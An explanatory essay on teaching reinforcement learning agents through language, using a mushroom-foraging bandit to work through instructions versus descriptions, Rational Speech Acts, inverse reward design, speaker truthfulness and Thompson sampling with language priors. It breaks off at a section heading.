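# Teaching reinforcement learning agents with language: faster learning and recovery of the intended reward

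## Learning from reward and learning from what people say

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that brought higher rewards. Language gives the agent a second source of information, because a person who already knows what is good can put some of that knowledge into words. Researchers hope this will help the agent learn in fewer attempts and pursue what the person actually wants, which the reward can capture poorly.

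Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, set out the standard vocabulary. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. The reward function gives each action in each state a number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing, usually a probability for every action in every state, and a good policy is one that collects a lot of reward over the long run. When the agent doesn't know the reward function in advance, it has to estimate the worth of actions from experience. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s and corrects it after every step:

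Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. γ sets how much later rewards count, and α sets the size of the correction. In a task that ends after one step, the middle term disappears. If an agent in such a task starts with an estimate of 0, uses α = 0.5 and receives a reward of 2 every time, its estimates will be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2.

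An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value could settle on a mediocre action and never learn about the others. So it has to explore by sometimes taking an action that currently looks worse. The simplest scheme takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise.

Exploration takes many attempts. In *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning*, Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2008) trained agents on a small simulated soccer task with three attackers against two opponents, and a reward of 1 for a goal and nothing otherwise. Random play scored in about 1% of games. The agents needed roughly 2,000 games to reach their ceiling of scoring in about 50%, partly because, as Torrey and colleagues point out, nobody had told them the object of the game.

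### The mushroom task

A contextual bandit is a simplified version of the problem. The agent makes a series of choices, each from a new set of options. No choice affects what comes later, so the agent only has to work out which options are worth choosing and doesn't need to plan. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) built a contextual bandit around mushroom foraging that is small enough to work through by hand. Each mushroom is worth the value of its colour plus the value of its texture.

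| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Green (+2)** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Red (0)** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Blue (−2)** | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Each patch has three different kinds of mushroom out of these nine, and the agent picks one. There are 84 possible patches. An agent that knows all the values and always picks the best of the three averages 1.75 per patch, while one that picks at random averages 0.

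The reward of mushroom a is R(a, w) = w · φ(a). The list φ(a) has six entries, one for each colour and texture, with a 1 where the mushroom has that feature and a 0 elsewhere. The agent can see φ(a) but has to learn w, the list of the six feature values. Because different kinds of mushroom share features, tasting one solid green mushroom also gives evidence about striped green ones.

Regret is the total reward an agent misses while learning. Each pick adds the value of the best mushroom in the patch minus the value of the one the agent picked. If a patch holds spotted red (1), striped red (−1) and solid blue (−2), and the agent picks striped red, its regret grows by 2. Once the agent has learned the mushrooms' values, its regret curve goes flat. In simulations by Sumers and colleagues, an agent without advice accumulated 12.14 points of regret over its first 25 picks.

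### Why the reward is hard to write down

In the mushroom task, the experimenters chose w, and the game scores choices by it. Outside a game, somebody has to supply the reward function. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, a companion paper by Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), calls such functions notoriously difficult to specify. Even one with six numbers can go wrong. Suppose a forager who loves green mushrooms writes down "1 point for green, 0 for anything else." Nothing in the rule is false about green mushrooms, but it omits texture, so the agent treats spotted green and striped green as equal. In the 20 patches without a green mushroom, it is as likely to pick a striped blue one, the worst of the nine kinds, as any other. It averages about 1.29 points over all 84 patches instead of 1.75.

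A second difficulty is that the right reward differs from person to person. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household cleaning robot. A manufacturer can program it to use a power outlet, but whether it should recharge in the kitchen or the living room depends on the household.

An agent can learn the reward function from people, and the two main ways of doing so don't require language. In one of these, inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches an expert act, usually assumes the expert is acting optimally, and looks for a reward function that would make those actions the best ones.

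The weakness of this method is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every feature value, for instance, changes no choice. Other ambiguities affect which choice looks best. Suppose the expert picks spotted red over solid blue and striped blue. The expert may prefer red to blue and not care about texture, or may like spots and not care about colour, and either explanation fits the choice. Now the agent comes alone to a patch with solid red, spotted blue and striped blue. It should take the solid red if the first explanation is right, and the spotted blue if the second is. By the true values solid red is better (0 against −1), but the agent could not have learned that from the expert's one choice.

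An agent can reduce the ambiguity by asking for preference comparisons. It offers the person two options, or two whole stretches of behaviour, and the person indicates which is better. The agent can decide between the two accounts above with a single comparison, by offering the expert a solid red mushroom and a spotted blue one and seeing which the expert eats. But each answer carries little information, because it doesn't show how much better the chosen option is. After learning that spotted red beats solid red, the agent still doesn't know whether spots are worth a little or a lot, and it has to ask about further pairs that trade spots against colour.

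Both methods also limit the agent to options that somebody can put in front of the expert. Speakers don't have this limit because, as Sumers and colleagues argue in *How to talk so AI will learn*, they can talk about actions and features that are not physically present, including rare or dangerous ones. For example, a learner can hear that a mushroom is poisonous without having to eat it.

### Instructions, descriptions and evaluative feedback

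What people say to a learner comes in several forms, and they carry different information.

An *instruction* names an action to take, such as "Take the spotted red mushroom." It determines the choice in the 28 of 84 patches (one in three) that contain that kind of mushroom, but it gives no explicit information about the other patches.

A *description* gives the value of a feature of the world, such as "Green mushrooms are worth +2." It doesn't specify an action, so the agent has to work out what to pick. But it applies more widely, since 64 of the 84 patches contain at least one green mushroom.

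*Evaluative feedback* is praise or criticism of what the agent has just done. For example, the agent picks a solid blue mushroom and the person says, "That was a bad choice." Such a comment is easy to give, but it is ambiguous in much the same way as the evidence in inverse reinforcement learning. The problem could be the mushroom's color or its texture, or the agent could have passed over a better mushroom. Some systems feed praise and criticism to the agent as rewards of +1 and −1 without resolving the ambiguity. Sumers and colleagues caution in the same paper that people do not typically give reward and punishment the way the classical theory assumes.

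The boundaries between the forms are not always clear. "You should have taken the green one" names an action but comes after the fact. Sumers, Ho and colleagues class it as imperative feedback, a command in retrospect, while Najar and Chetouani call it corrective feedback, to distinguish it from feedback that only evaluates. Najar and Chetouani also found the word "advice" used for nearly everything from single commands to demonstrations. They define it as a teaching signal that the teacher can give without carrying out the task, which excludes demonstrations.

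### Faster learning and the right goal

A claim that language "helps" an agent can mean that the agent learns in fewer attempts or with less regret. It can also mean that the agent learns the speaker's reward function, or one close enough that the agent would choose as the speaker would in new situations. Evidence of faster learning or lower regret doesn't show that the agent has learned what the speaker wants.

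In the mushroom task, an agent with the wrong goal can have slightly lower regret after 25 picks than an agent that gets no advice. Suppose an agent is told "the green ones are good", takes this as the whole truth, and stops learning. It then follows the forager's careless rule of picking a green mushroom if possible and any mushroom otherwise. It needs no exploration and behaves consistently from the first pick. It loses about 0.46 points per patch, or 11.6 points over 25 picks, while the unadvised agent in the simulations lost 12.14 points over the same number of picks.

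If both agents keep running, the unadvised agent overtakes the advised one. Its losses shrink as its estimates improve, while the advised agent keeps losing 0.46 per patch and will still be eating striped blue mushrooms after a thousand patches. A researcher could catch the problem early by comparing the advised agent's feature values with the true ones, or by testing it on patches without green. A learning curve over 25 picks would not reveal it. The problem would be even harder to see if the researcher scored the agent by the careless rule itself, because the agent would get a perfect score.

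In simulations that Sumers and colleagues ran on advice from real people, agents that obeyed instructions whenever possible learned quickly at first. But 57% of the instructions named a sub-optimal kind (for example, solid green when spotted green is worth more), and the agents kept picking that kind even after their own experience favored another.

### Early advice-taking agents

The idea of teaching machines by talking to them is about as old as artificial intelligence. Najar and Chetouani trace it to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that a machine might be taught English and then instructed much like a child, and to John McCarthy, who in 1959 described an "Advice Taker" that would learn from what people told it. Around 1980 Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues broke the process into five steps, none of which involves inferring why the adviser gave the advice: the system receives the advice,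 converts it into an internal representation, turns that into a usable form, integrates it with what the system already holds, and judges its value.

Maclin and Shavlik (1994), in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, added advice to a Q-learner that used a neural network to estimate action values. A human observer watched the agent and occasionally wrote suggestions, which had to be in a simple programming language. The method inserted each suggestion directly into the network, and reinforcement learning then continued to refine it. Lecture slides on the paper, *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (Nandivada, 2000), reproduce a rule from the test game: if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, move east and then north. According to the slides, agents that trained for 3,000 episodes without advice averaged a total reward of 1.32. Agents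 that received one piece of advice after the first 1,000 of their 3,000 episodes averaged between 1.72 and 2.01, depending on the advice. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, reported that further advice later in training could raise the reward again.

Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) tried to remove that requirement in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*. They used keepaway, a part of the RoboCup simulated soccer game in which three "keepers" try to keep the ball from two "takers" on a 20-by-20-metre field. The keeper with the ball either holds it or passes, and the keepers receive a constant reward for every moment they keep possession.

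Kuhlmann and colleagues tested the two parts of the project separately. The first part translated English into CLang, a formal language for coaching RoboCup teams. After training on English versions of CLang statements, the translator got about a third of new sentences completely right and most of the others mostly right. The second part applied CLang rules to a learning agent. Under one rule, the "hold advice", a keeper should hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres. Whenever a rule's condition was true, the system added 2.0 to the learned value of an action the rule recommended, or subtracted 2.0 from the value of an action it advised against. The agent then learned on top of the altered values, so it could "unlearn" bad advice by adjusting the learned part until it cancelled the 2.0 change.

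Kuhlmann and colleagues tested four rules, comparing five training runs with each rule to five runs without advice. Keepers played consistently better with the hold advice and with a rule for passing into an undefended quarter of the field. A rule for passing along open lanes helped less, and a rule against passing along the edges did not help consistently. Combining rules usually gave worse results than using single rules, possibly because conflicting recommendations cancelled each other out. The researchers were also surprised that keepers given the hold advice played better but did not learn faster.

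Torrey and colleagues later found the opposite pattern on their goal-scoring task. They gave the agent a rule to shoot when close to a part of the goal and at a wide enough angle from the goalkeeper, and treated it as a soft constraint that the agent's own data could override. Agents with the rule scored more often than those without it until about 1,750 training games. After that the two groups performed about the same, so the advice sped up learning but brought no lasting improvement. The contrast between the studies is weak evidence, because the keepaway study had so few runs and the two studies used different tasks and different ways of adding the advice. In both studies the game supplied the reward, so neither could show whether an agent had recovered what an adviser wanted.

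Later work let people phrase their instructions more freely, but the role of the language changed less. Krening's *Learning from Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* describes a system for a Mario video game that sorts the sentences of a person's ordinary English explanation into advice ("jump over chasms") and warnings ("do not fall into chasms"). The system still outputs a set of actions to take or avoid.

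All these agents treated language as a command or a rule about what to do. If somebody told a keepaway-style learner to take the spotted red mushroom, it would add 2.0 to the value of every spotted red mushroom, but the advice itself would not change the value it gave a spotted green one. A person who overheard the same advice would probably suspect that spots are good.

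## How a listener infers a reward function from an utterance

Someone who overhears "take the spotted red mushroom" can infer that spots are good by considering both the sentence and the speaker, who knows the mushrooms, was looking at a particular patch and could have recommended something else. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues build on an existing model of ordinary conversation to turn this reasoning into a calculation that an agent can carry out.

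### The Rational Speech Acts framework

Rational Speech Acts (RSA) is a framework from cognitive science that explains how people get from a speaker's words to what the speaker meant. It starts with a literal listener, who knows only the dictionary meanings of words. A speaker chooses words by thinking about how the literal listener would take them. A pragmatic listener then hears the words and reasons backwards to what the speaker must have had in mind. With u for the utterance and w for the state of the world:

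Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w)

Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β · U(u, w))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the weights on each line must be rescaled to add up to 1. ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if the utterance is true in world w and 0 if it is false. U(u, w) is how well the utterance serves the speaker's goal, and β is how reliably the speaker picks the best utterance, with β = 0 meaning the speaker picks at random. P(w) is the probability the listener gave to world w before hearing the utterance.

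In the standard example, Alice says "I ate some of the cookies" and Bob takes her to mean some but not all. Suppose there were three cookies, and Bob knows only that Alice ate at least one. "Some" is literally true whether she ate one, two or three, so if Bob takes her literally, he gives each possibility a probability of 1/3. "All" is true only if she ate three.

The RSA speaker usually aims to be informative, that is, to make the literal listener believe the truth as strongly as possible: U(u, w) = ln L₀(w | u). With β = 1, Alice chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability that literal Bob would assign to the truth after hearing it. If she ate all three cookies, "all" has weight 1 and "some" has weight 1/3, so she says "all" three times out of four. If she ate one or two, "all" would be false, so she always says "some". When pragmatic Bob hears "some", he therefore gives weights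 of 1, 1 and 1/4 to her having eaten one, two and three cookies. His probability that she ate all three is 0.25/2.25, or 1/9, down from 1/3. If he thinks Alice chooses her words more carefully (β = 3), it drops below 2%.

Bob's conclusion depends on what else Alice could have said and on how she chooses what to say. If he is wrong about either, his inference will be wrong too, even if he knows what "some" means.

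### A speaker who wants the listener to choose well

Informativeness concerns only what the listener believes. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, illustrate the problem with a friend who is about to step into a busy street. If remarks are judged only by how much uncertainty they remove, one about a passing cloud can be as good as one about an oncoming car. The listener in standard RSA doesn't consider relevance either. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* points out that this listener gives each possible answer credence according to how well the utterance would have served a speaker who had that answer in mind.

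*How to talk so AI will learn* therefore gives the speaker a different goal, which is to maximise the reward that the listener collects. The speaker knows all the feature values, sees the mushroom patch in front of the listener, and makes one remark. The listener then makes H choices, the first in this patch and the rest in patches that the speaker can't foresee. H is the horizon. At H = 1 the speaker is like a guide standing next to a forager, and at a large H more like someone teaching a class before the students go out alone. The utterance's value combines what it earns now with what it earns later:

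U_present = Σ π(a | u, s) · R(a, w), summed over the mushrooms a in the present patch s

U_future = the average of U_present over all 84 possible patches

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

Here π(a | u, s) is the probability that a literal listener picks mushroom a after hearing u. U is the average reward per pick over the whole trip. In the companion paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers and colleagues use the total instead, U_present + (H − 1) · U_future. Both versions rank utterances identically, but with the total, the differences in utility between utterances grow with H, so for the same β a speaker with a longer horizon chooses the best utterance more often.

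Calculating π requires a rule for how the literal listener uses each kind of utterance. A listener who hears an instruction takes the named mushroom if it is in the patch and otherwise picks at random. Sumers and colleagues therefore call an instruction a "partial policy".

The literal listener starts by treating the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 as equally likely for every feature. When it hears a description such as "Green is +2", it rules out every reward function in which green has a different value. Its beliefs about the other features don't change, so each unmentioned feature still has an expected value of 0. The listener then picks each mushroom with a probability proportional to exp(3 × its expected reward). It therefore favors a green mushroom over a non-green one by odds of about 400 to 1 after "Green is +2", compared with about 20 to 1 after "Green is +1".

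In the model, the speaker can choose from nine instructions and 30 descriptions (six features times five values), and the descriptions do not have to be true.

### One patch in numbers

Suppose the listener faces a spotted red mushroom (+1), a striped red one (−1) and a spotted blue one (−1).

"Take the spotted red mushroom" earns 1 point here but is less useful in later patches. The listener earns 1 again in the 28 patches that contain a spotted red mushroom. In the other 56, it picks at random among mushrooms worth −1/8 on average (all nine values add up to 0, so the other eight add up to −1). The future value is (28 × 1 − 56 × 1/8)/84 = 0.25.

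"Green is +2" doesn't help in the current patch, which has no green mushroom, so the listener picks at random and earns −0.33 on average. In the 64 patches with a green mushroom, the listener takes one, worth 2 on average. In the other 20, it picks at random among red and blue mushrooms, which average −1. A listener that never makes a mistake would therefore average (128 − 20)/84, or 1.29, across all 84 patches. The literal listener occasionally makes one, so it averages 1.28.

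| Horizon H | "Take the spotted red mushroom" | "Green is +2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.12 |

Giving the description instead of the instruction loses 1.33 points in this patch and gains about 1.03 in each later one. It takes two later patches to make up the loss, so the description is better from H = 3. A speaker choosing from all 39 utterances would switch at the same point, since no other utterance scores higher than the better of these two at any horizon.

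Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a nearly optimal speaker in all 84 patches. At H = 1, instructions earned the maximum average of 1.75. In the companion paper, they report that speakers who had both kinds of utterance used only descriptions once H was above 2. The value of H at which speakers switch depends on the number of mushrooms in the patch. With three in view, a single description is often enough to pick out the best one, so descriptions do almost as well as instructions even at H = 1. With more mushrooms, the best one is harder to pick out with a description, but a speaker can always name it in an instruction.

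### From the words back to the rewards

The literal listener takes an instruction as a command and learns nothing about rewards from it. The pragmatic listener asks which reward functions would have led a helpful speaker to say this. If it knows the horizon, it computes

L₁(w | u, s, H) ∝ S₁(u | w, s, H) · P(w)

The listener applies Bayes' rule, using the speaker model as the likelihood. The full calculation covers 15,625 reward functions (five values for each of six features), but a reduced version shows how it works. This version uses the same patch, with H = 1 and β = 3, and the speaker chooses only among the three instructions that name a mushroom in the patch. The listener starts with 25% on each of four hypotheses, which combine whether colour matters (red 0, blue −2) with whether texture matters (spotted +1, striped −1).

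| What matters | Spotted red | Striped red | Spotted blue | Chance that the speaker says "take the spotted red" | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and texture | 1 | −1 | −1 | 99.5% | 43% |
| Colour only | 0 | 0 | −2 | 49.9% | 21% |
| Texture only | 1 | −1 | 1 | 49.9% | 21% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3% | 14% |

The probability that spots are good has risen from 50% to 64%, although the speaker said nothing about the value of spots. Suppose the listener now comes to a patch with three green mushrooms: one spotted, one solid and one striped. A literal listener finds no spotted red mushroom, so it picks at random. The pragmatic listener, using the same choice rule as before, takes the spotted green one 86% of the time.

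The pragmatic listener can also infer more from a description than it literally states. In the simulations of Sumers and colleagues, a listener who heard "Green is +2" also concluded that no texture was likely to be worth +2 or −2, because the speaker might well have mentioned such a texture instead.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already applied this kind of backwards reasoning to numerical reward functions written by engineers. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours dirt over grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice had not considered. Her function therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

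Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written function as evidence about what Alice wants. In the places where she tested the robot, a function that penalised lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour as the one she wrote. The robot should therefore consider both equally likely. Formally, they assume that Alice tends to write functions that work well in her training environment:

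P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w · φ(ξ)])

w̃ is the function that she wrote, w is what she really wants, and M̃ is the training environment. φ(ξ) lists the features of the path ξ that the robot takes. The expectation is the true reward that a robot following w̃ would collect in M̃. The robot then inverts this formula to get a probability for each w. They combine the result with risk-averse planning, so that the robot stays away from terrain whose value it can't be sure of.

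This is the mushroom speaker at H = 1, with a written function in place of the sentence and the training environment in place of the patch in view. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves describe their method as pragmatic interpretation with the reward designer as the speaker. The method would also have helped the agent that followed the forager's careless rule. If the agent knew that the forager wrote the rule for patches full of green mushrooms, it would remain uncertain about blue ones.

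The calculation is much easier with sentences than with reward functions. To rescale the weights in inverse reward design, a robot would have to solve a planning problem for every function that Alice might have written. One of the paper's approximations avoids this by having the robot work out how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's function, treat that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. The mushroom listener compares only 39 utterances in one-step choices, so it can do the calculation exactly.

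Language is harder in another respect. Unlike a reward designer, who works with a known training environment, a speaker may be thinking of patches that nobody has seen yet, and usually doesn't say how many.

### What if the speaker isn't teaching?

The horizon changes what an instruction means. At H = 1, "take the spotted red mushroom" means that it is the best of three mushrooms. If the listener thinks the same speaker is advising it for a long trip, it will infer that spotted red is one of the best of all nine kinds, since otherwise the speaker would have named a better one. It may then pass over a solid green mushroom (worth 2) for a spotted red one (worth 1).

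Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, analysed this kind of mistake for demonstrations. Their literal human simply does the task well, while their pedagogic human acts so as to teach. A literal robot assumes it is watching a literal human, and a pedagogic robot assumes it is watching a pedagogic one. Suppose a robot knows that walking on pavement is allowed but doesn't know whether walking on grass is. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to walk on either, but a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A literal robot that starts at 50% and sees somebody on the pavement lowers its probability that grass is allowed to 1/3. A pedagogic robot rules it out entirely, because a teacher would have used the grass, but that certainty is unjustified if the person was just going somewhere.

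Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one in any game where human and robot share the same payoff:

pedagogic human, pedagogic robot ≥ pedagogic human, literal robot ≥ literal human, literal robot ≥ literal human, pedagogic robot

A pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot can't raise the payoff. With a literal robot, a pedagogic human by definition does at least as well as a literal human. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so pairing that human with a pedagogic robot instead can't raise the payoff either. A robot that doesn't know which kind of human it has is therefore safer assuming the human is literal.

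The results with people were less favourable to the pedagogic robot than the theorem was. Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which sixty people moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions, and the robot had to infer the true one. In half of the experiment, participants were told that another person would learn from their path and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

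Part of the explanation seems to be that would-be teachers don't always teach, since the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have differed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

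The reply of Sumers and colleagues is to let the listener infer the horizon along with the rewards:

L₁(w | u, s) ∝ Σ S₁(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w), summed over the possible horizons H

This can work because the form of an utterance is a clue to the horizon. In a simplified case, the listener already knows the feature values and is unsure only whether H is 1 or 4. When choosing between the two utterances in the first table with β = 3, a speaker with H = 1 gives the instruction 98% of the time and a speaker with H = 4 gives it 21% of the time. A listener who starts at 50–50 should therefore put 82% on H = 1 after hearing the instruction, or 98% on H = 4 after hearing the description. The actual listener has to infer the feature values and the horizon together, so its conclusions are less certain.

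In the companion paper's simulations, Sumers and colleagues paired speakers at H = 1 with pragmatic listeners who assumed longer horizons. These listeners overgeneralised and did worse than a literal listener, as Milli and Dragan's argument would suggest. A listener who inferred the horizon, starting with equal probabilities on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, avoided this loss but made more cautious inferences than a listener who knew the horizon.

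It is less clear how far this answers the objection, because Milli and Dragan tried a similar fix without success. They gave the pedagogic robot a model in which people mix literal and pedagogic actions. This model predicted the demonstrations far better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic one, but the robot's inferences about the reward didn't improve.

They also showed that a model can get better at predicting behaviour while getting worse at inferring goals. In their example, a person has one of two goals and can take one of three actions, and only the middle action is compatible with both goals. Three of the nine observations are middle actions, one from a person with the first goal and two from people with the second. An accurate model treats both goals as equally likely when it sees the middle action. A second model wrongly assumes that people with the second goal take that action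 twice as often as they do. It is four times worse at predicting the nine observations, but it favours the second goal whenever it sees the middle action, which is correct two times out of three. It therefore gives the true goals a higher overall probability (0.148 against 0.125).

The horizon model has an advantage over the mixture model because people who want to direct one choice say visibly different things from people who want to teach, while a path across a grid doesn't show which of the two someone is doing. But inferring the horizon protects the listener only against a wrong horizon. The listener still assumes that it knows what the words mean and that the speaker wants it to do well. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* relaxes the second assumption with a Bayesian listener that takes the speaker's self-interest into account. Even with an entirely well-meaning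 speaker, though, the model gets something wrong.

### Exaggeration and truthfulness

A speaker who cares only about the listener's reward has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a patch contains a spotted red mushroom (reward 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). If the speaker truthfully says "Spotted is +1", the literal listener picks the spotted mushroom 91% of the time and earns 0.77 on average. If the speaker says "Spotted is +2", the listener picks it more than 99% of the time and earns 0.99 on average. At β = 3, the model's speaker would choose the false description about 1.9 times as often as the true one.

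Sumers and colleagues had seen this in their 2021 simulations, which used coloured shapes with the same values as the mushrooms. Their speakers could only use descriptions. One kind chose descriptions to make the listener's beliefs true, another to get it to take the single best action, and a third to maximise its expected reward, which is the same as maximising U_present.

| Speaker's goal | True utterances | Reward in the patch in view | Reward over all patches |
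|---|---|---|---|
| True beliefs | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Best single action | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Highest expected reward | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The speakers who made inaccurate statements more than doubled the listener's reward in the visible patch, but across all patches they did slightly worse than a speaker who made true statements at random.

When Sumers and colleagues let the speakers consider all nine objects at once, the expected-reward speaker told the truth 53% of the time and the reward over all patches rose to 0.95. A perfectly optimal version always said "Green is +2" and earned 1.28, the same as in the worked example. Some of this honesty may come from the scale. Green is worth +2, which is the largest number a speaker can say, so the speaker cannot exaggerate the most useful fact.

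Exaggeration can also improve a listener's choices while giving it a false belief about the reward. In the model, "Spotted is +2" earns more over all 84 patches than the true "Spotted is +1" (0.64 against 0.56), because a wavering listener follows the good advice more consistently. But if the listener later learns that red is worth 0 and blue −2, it will consider a spotted blue mushroom as good as a solid red one, when it is actually worth one point less.

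Unlike this speaker, the people Sumers and colleagues asked to advise mushroom pickers almost always chose true descriptions, even when an exaggerated one would have earned the listener more. The pragmatic listener expects exaggeration, so it doesn't take stated values literally. After hearing "Spotted is +1", it still considers +2 quite plausible. This mismatch probably helps explain why, with people's utterances, pragmatic inference did better than literal interpretation for instructions but slightly worse for descriptions.

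Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, changed the speaker's goal to include both. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a page of code documentation on co-author Robert Hawkins's website, gives the formula:

U = λ · U_R + (1 − λ) · U_T − C

U_R is relevance, or how much the utterance improves the listener's choices. U_T is +1 for a true utterance and −1 for a false one, and C is the effort of producing the utterance. λ sets the balance between relevance and truth, from only truth at λ = 0 to only relevance at λ = 1. The speaker may still choose a false utterance if it increases the listener's reward enough to outweigh the penalty for being false.

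In the patch above, with U_R equal to the present reward and no penalty for effort, exaggerating would be worthwhile only if λ were above about 0.90. Sumers and colleagues tested the combined goal in two experiments. In the first, people chose freely from the 30 descriptions, and the best-fitting λ was 0.55. In the second, they judged whether to endorse particular utterances, and the best-fitting λ was 0.75. When truthfulness and relevance conflicted, people traded one off against the other gradually and did not put either first.

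These experiments concern speakers, but the change would also affect what a listener can infer. Suppose the listener knows that spots are equally likely to be worth +1 or +2, and that the speaker in the patch above will state one of these values. The listener hears "Spotted is +1". If it assumes the speaker cares only about reward, with β = 3, its probability that the statement is true rises from 50% to 54%. If it assumes λ = 0.55 instead, the probability rises to 96%.

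But the right value of λ depends on the speaker and the situation. In conditions that pushed people towards truth or relevance, the fitted values ranged from 0.15 to 0.90. Over that range, the same listener's confidence in "Spotted is +1" should vary between 99% and 72%. A listener that assumes a fixed λ can therefore misjudge a speaker, much as one that assumes a fixed horizon can.

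## Ways to combine language with trial and error, and what theory says about speed

One utterance leaves most feature values unspecified, and the listener may have misjudged the speaker. An agent that can also taste mushrooms therefore needs a rule for combining what it heard with the rewards it collects. Designers have used language to shape four things: the agent's starting beliefs, its reward, its choice of action, and the attempts it learns from. The choice among these affects how easily the agent can recover from bad advice.

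### Language as a prior

Thompson sampling is an exploration method for agents that keep probabilities over reward functions. Before each choice, the agent draws one reward function at random according to those probabilities and takes the action that would be best if that function were true. It then updates the probabilities with the reward it receives. An agent that is unsure about the value of spots will draw a high value in some patches and a low value in others, so it sometimes tries spotted mushrooms. As it becomes more certain, its draws vary less and it explores less.

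In Sumers and colleagues' version, the agent's beliefs about the six feature values start as separate Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with mean 0 and variance 5. Each tasting returns the mushroom's value plus random noise with variance 1. Suppose the agent tastes a spotted green mushroom and receives 3. It can't tell how much came from the colour and how much from the texture, so both estimates rise equally, from 0 to 3 × 5/(5 + 5 + 1), or about 1.36.

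The agent uses language when it draws a reward function. It now draws at least 100 candidates, rounds their values to whole numbers, and discards any candidate with a value outside the range from −2 to 2. It weights each remaining candidate by the probability that the listener gave it after hearing the utterance, and picks one according to those weights. If the agent had heard "Green is +2" and taken it literally, only candidates with that value for green would keep more than negligible weight. That leaves 1 of the 3 points to attribute to spots, so the estimate for spots becomes 1 × 5/(5 + 1), or about 0.83 if we ignore the rounding. The true value is 1, so the utterance about green has improved what the agent learns about spots from its own tasting.

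As experience accumulates, the Gaussians narrow and the candidates become more alike, so the sentence matters less. Sumers and colleagues tested this combination with utterances from real people and found that it reduced regret.

False or misread utterances cause problems for this method. A few utterances in the mushroom experiment were false, such as "Spotted is −1" when spots were worth +1. An agent that took this as certain would give every other value for spots a probability of zero, and no amount of tasting could raise it. Sumers and colleagues therefore gave reward functions that an utterance contradicted a very small weight rather than zero.

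Even so, the agent may be slow to discover the mistake, because it avoids the evidence it needs. Suppose spots are truly worth +1, but the agent, which already knows the values of the colours, gives that a probability of 1% and gives −1 a probability of 99%. In some patches, a spotted mushroom is the best choice only if spots are good. Thompson sampling takes each action with the probability that it is the best one, so the agent will need about 100 such patches, on average, to eat its first spotted mushroom. Eating it will typically multiply the odds that spots are worth +1 by about 7, which raises the probability to only 7%.

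Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked out how the prior affects regret in a simple case with two actions and two candidate models of the rewards. If the prior gives the true model probability p, the worst-case regret after T choices grows like √(T/p) when p is small and like √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. Lowering p from 4% to 1% therefore doubles the worst-case regret, and raising it from 96% to 99% halves it.

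In the hard cases behind the √(T/p) result, one action gives the same reward under both models, so an agent that wrongly prefers this action learns nothing by taking it. A wrong belief is easier to correct in the mushroom task, because an agent that thinks spots are a bad sign may still eat a spotted green mushroom for its colour and learn about spots that way. Liu and Li assumed no shared features like these and left open how robust Thompson sampling is when there are some.

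### Language as an extra reward

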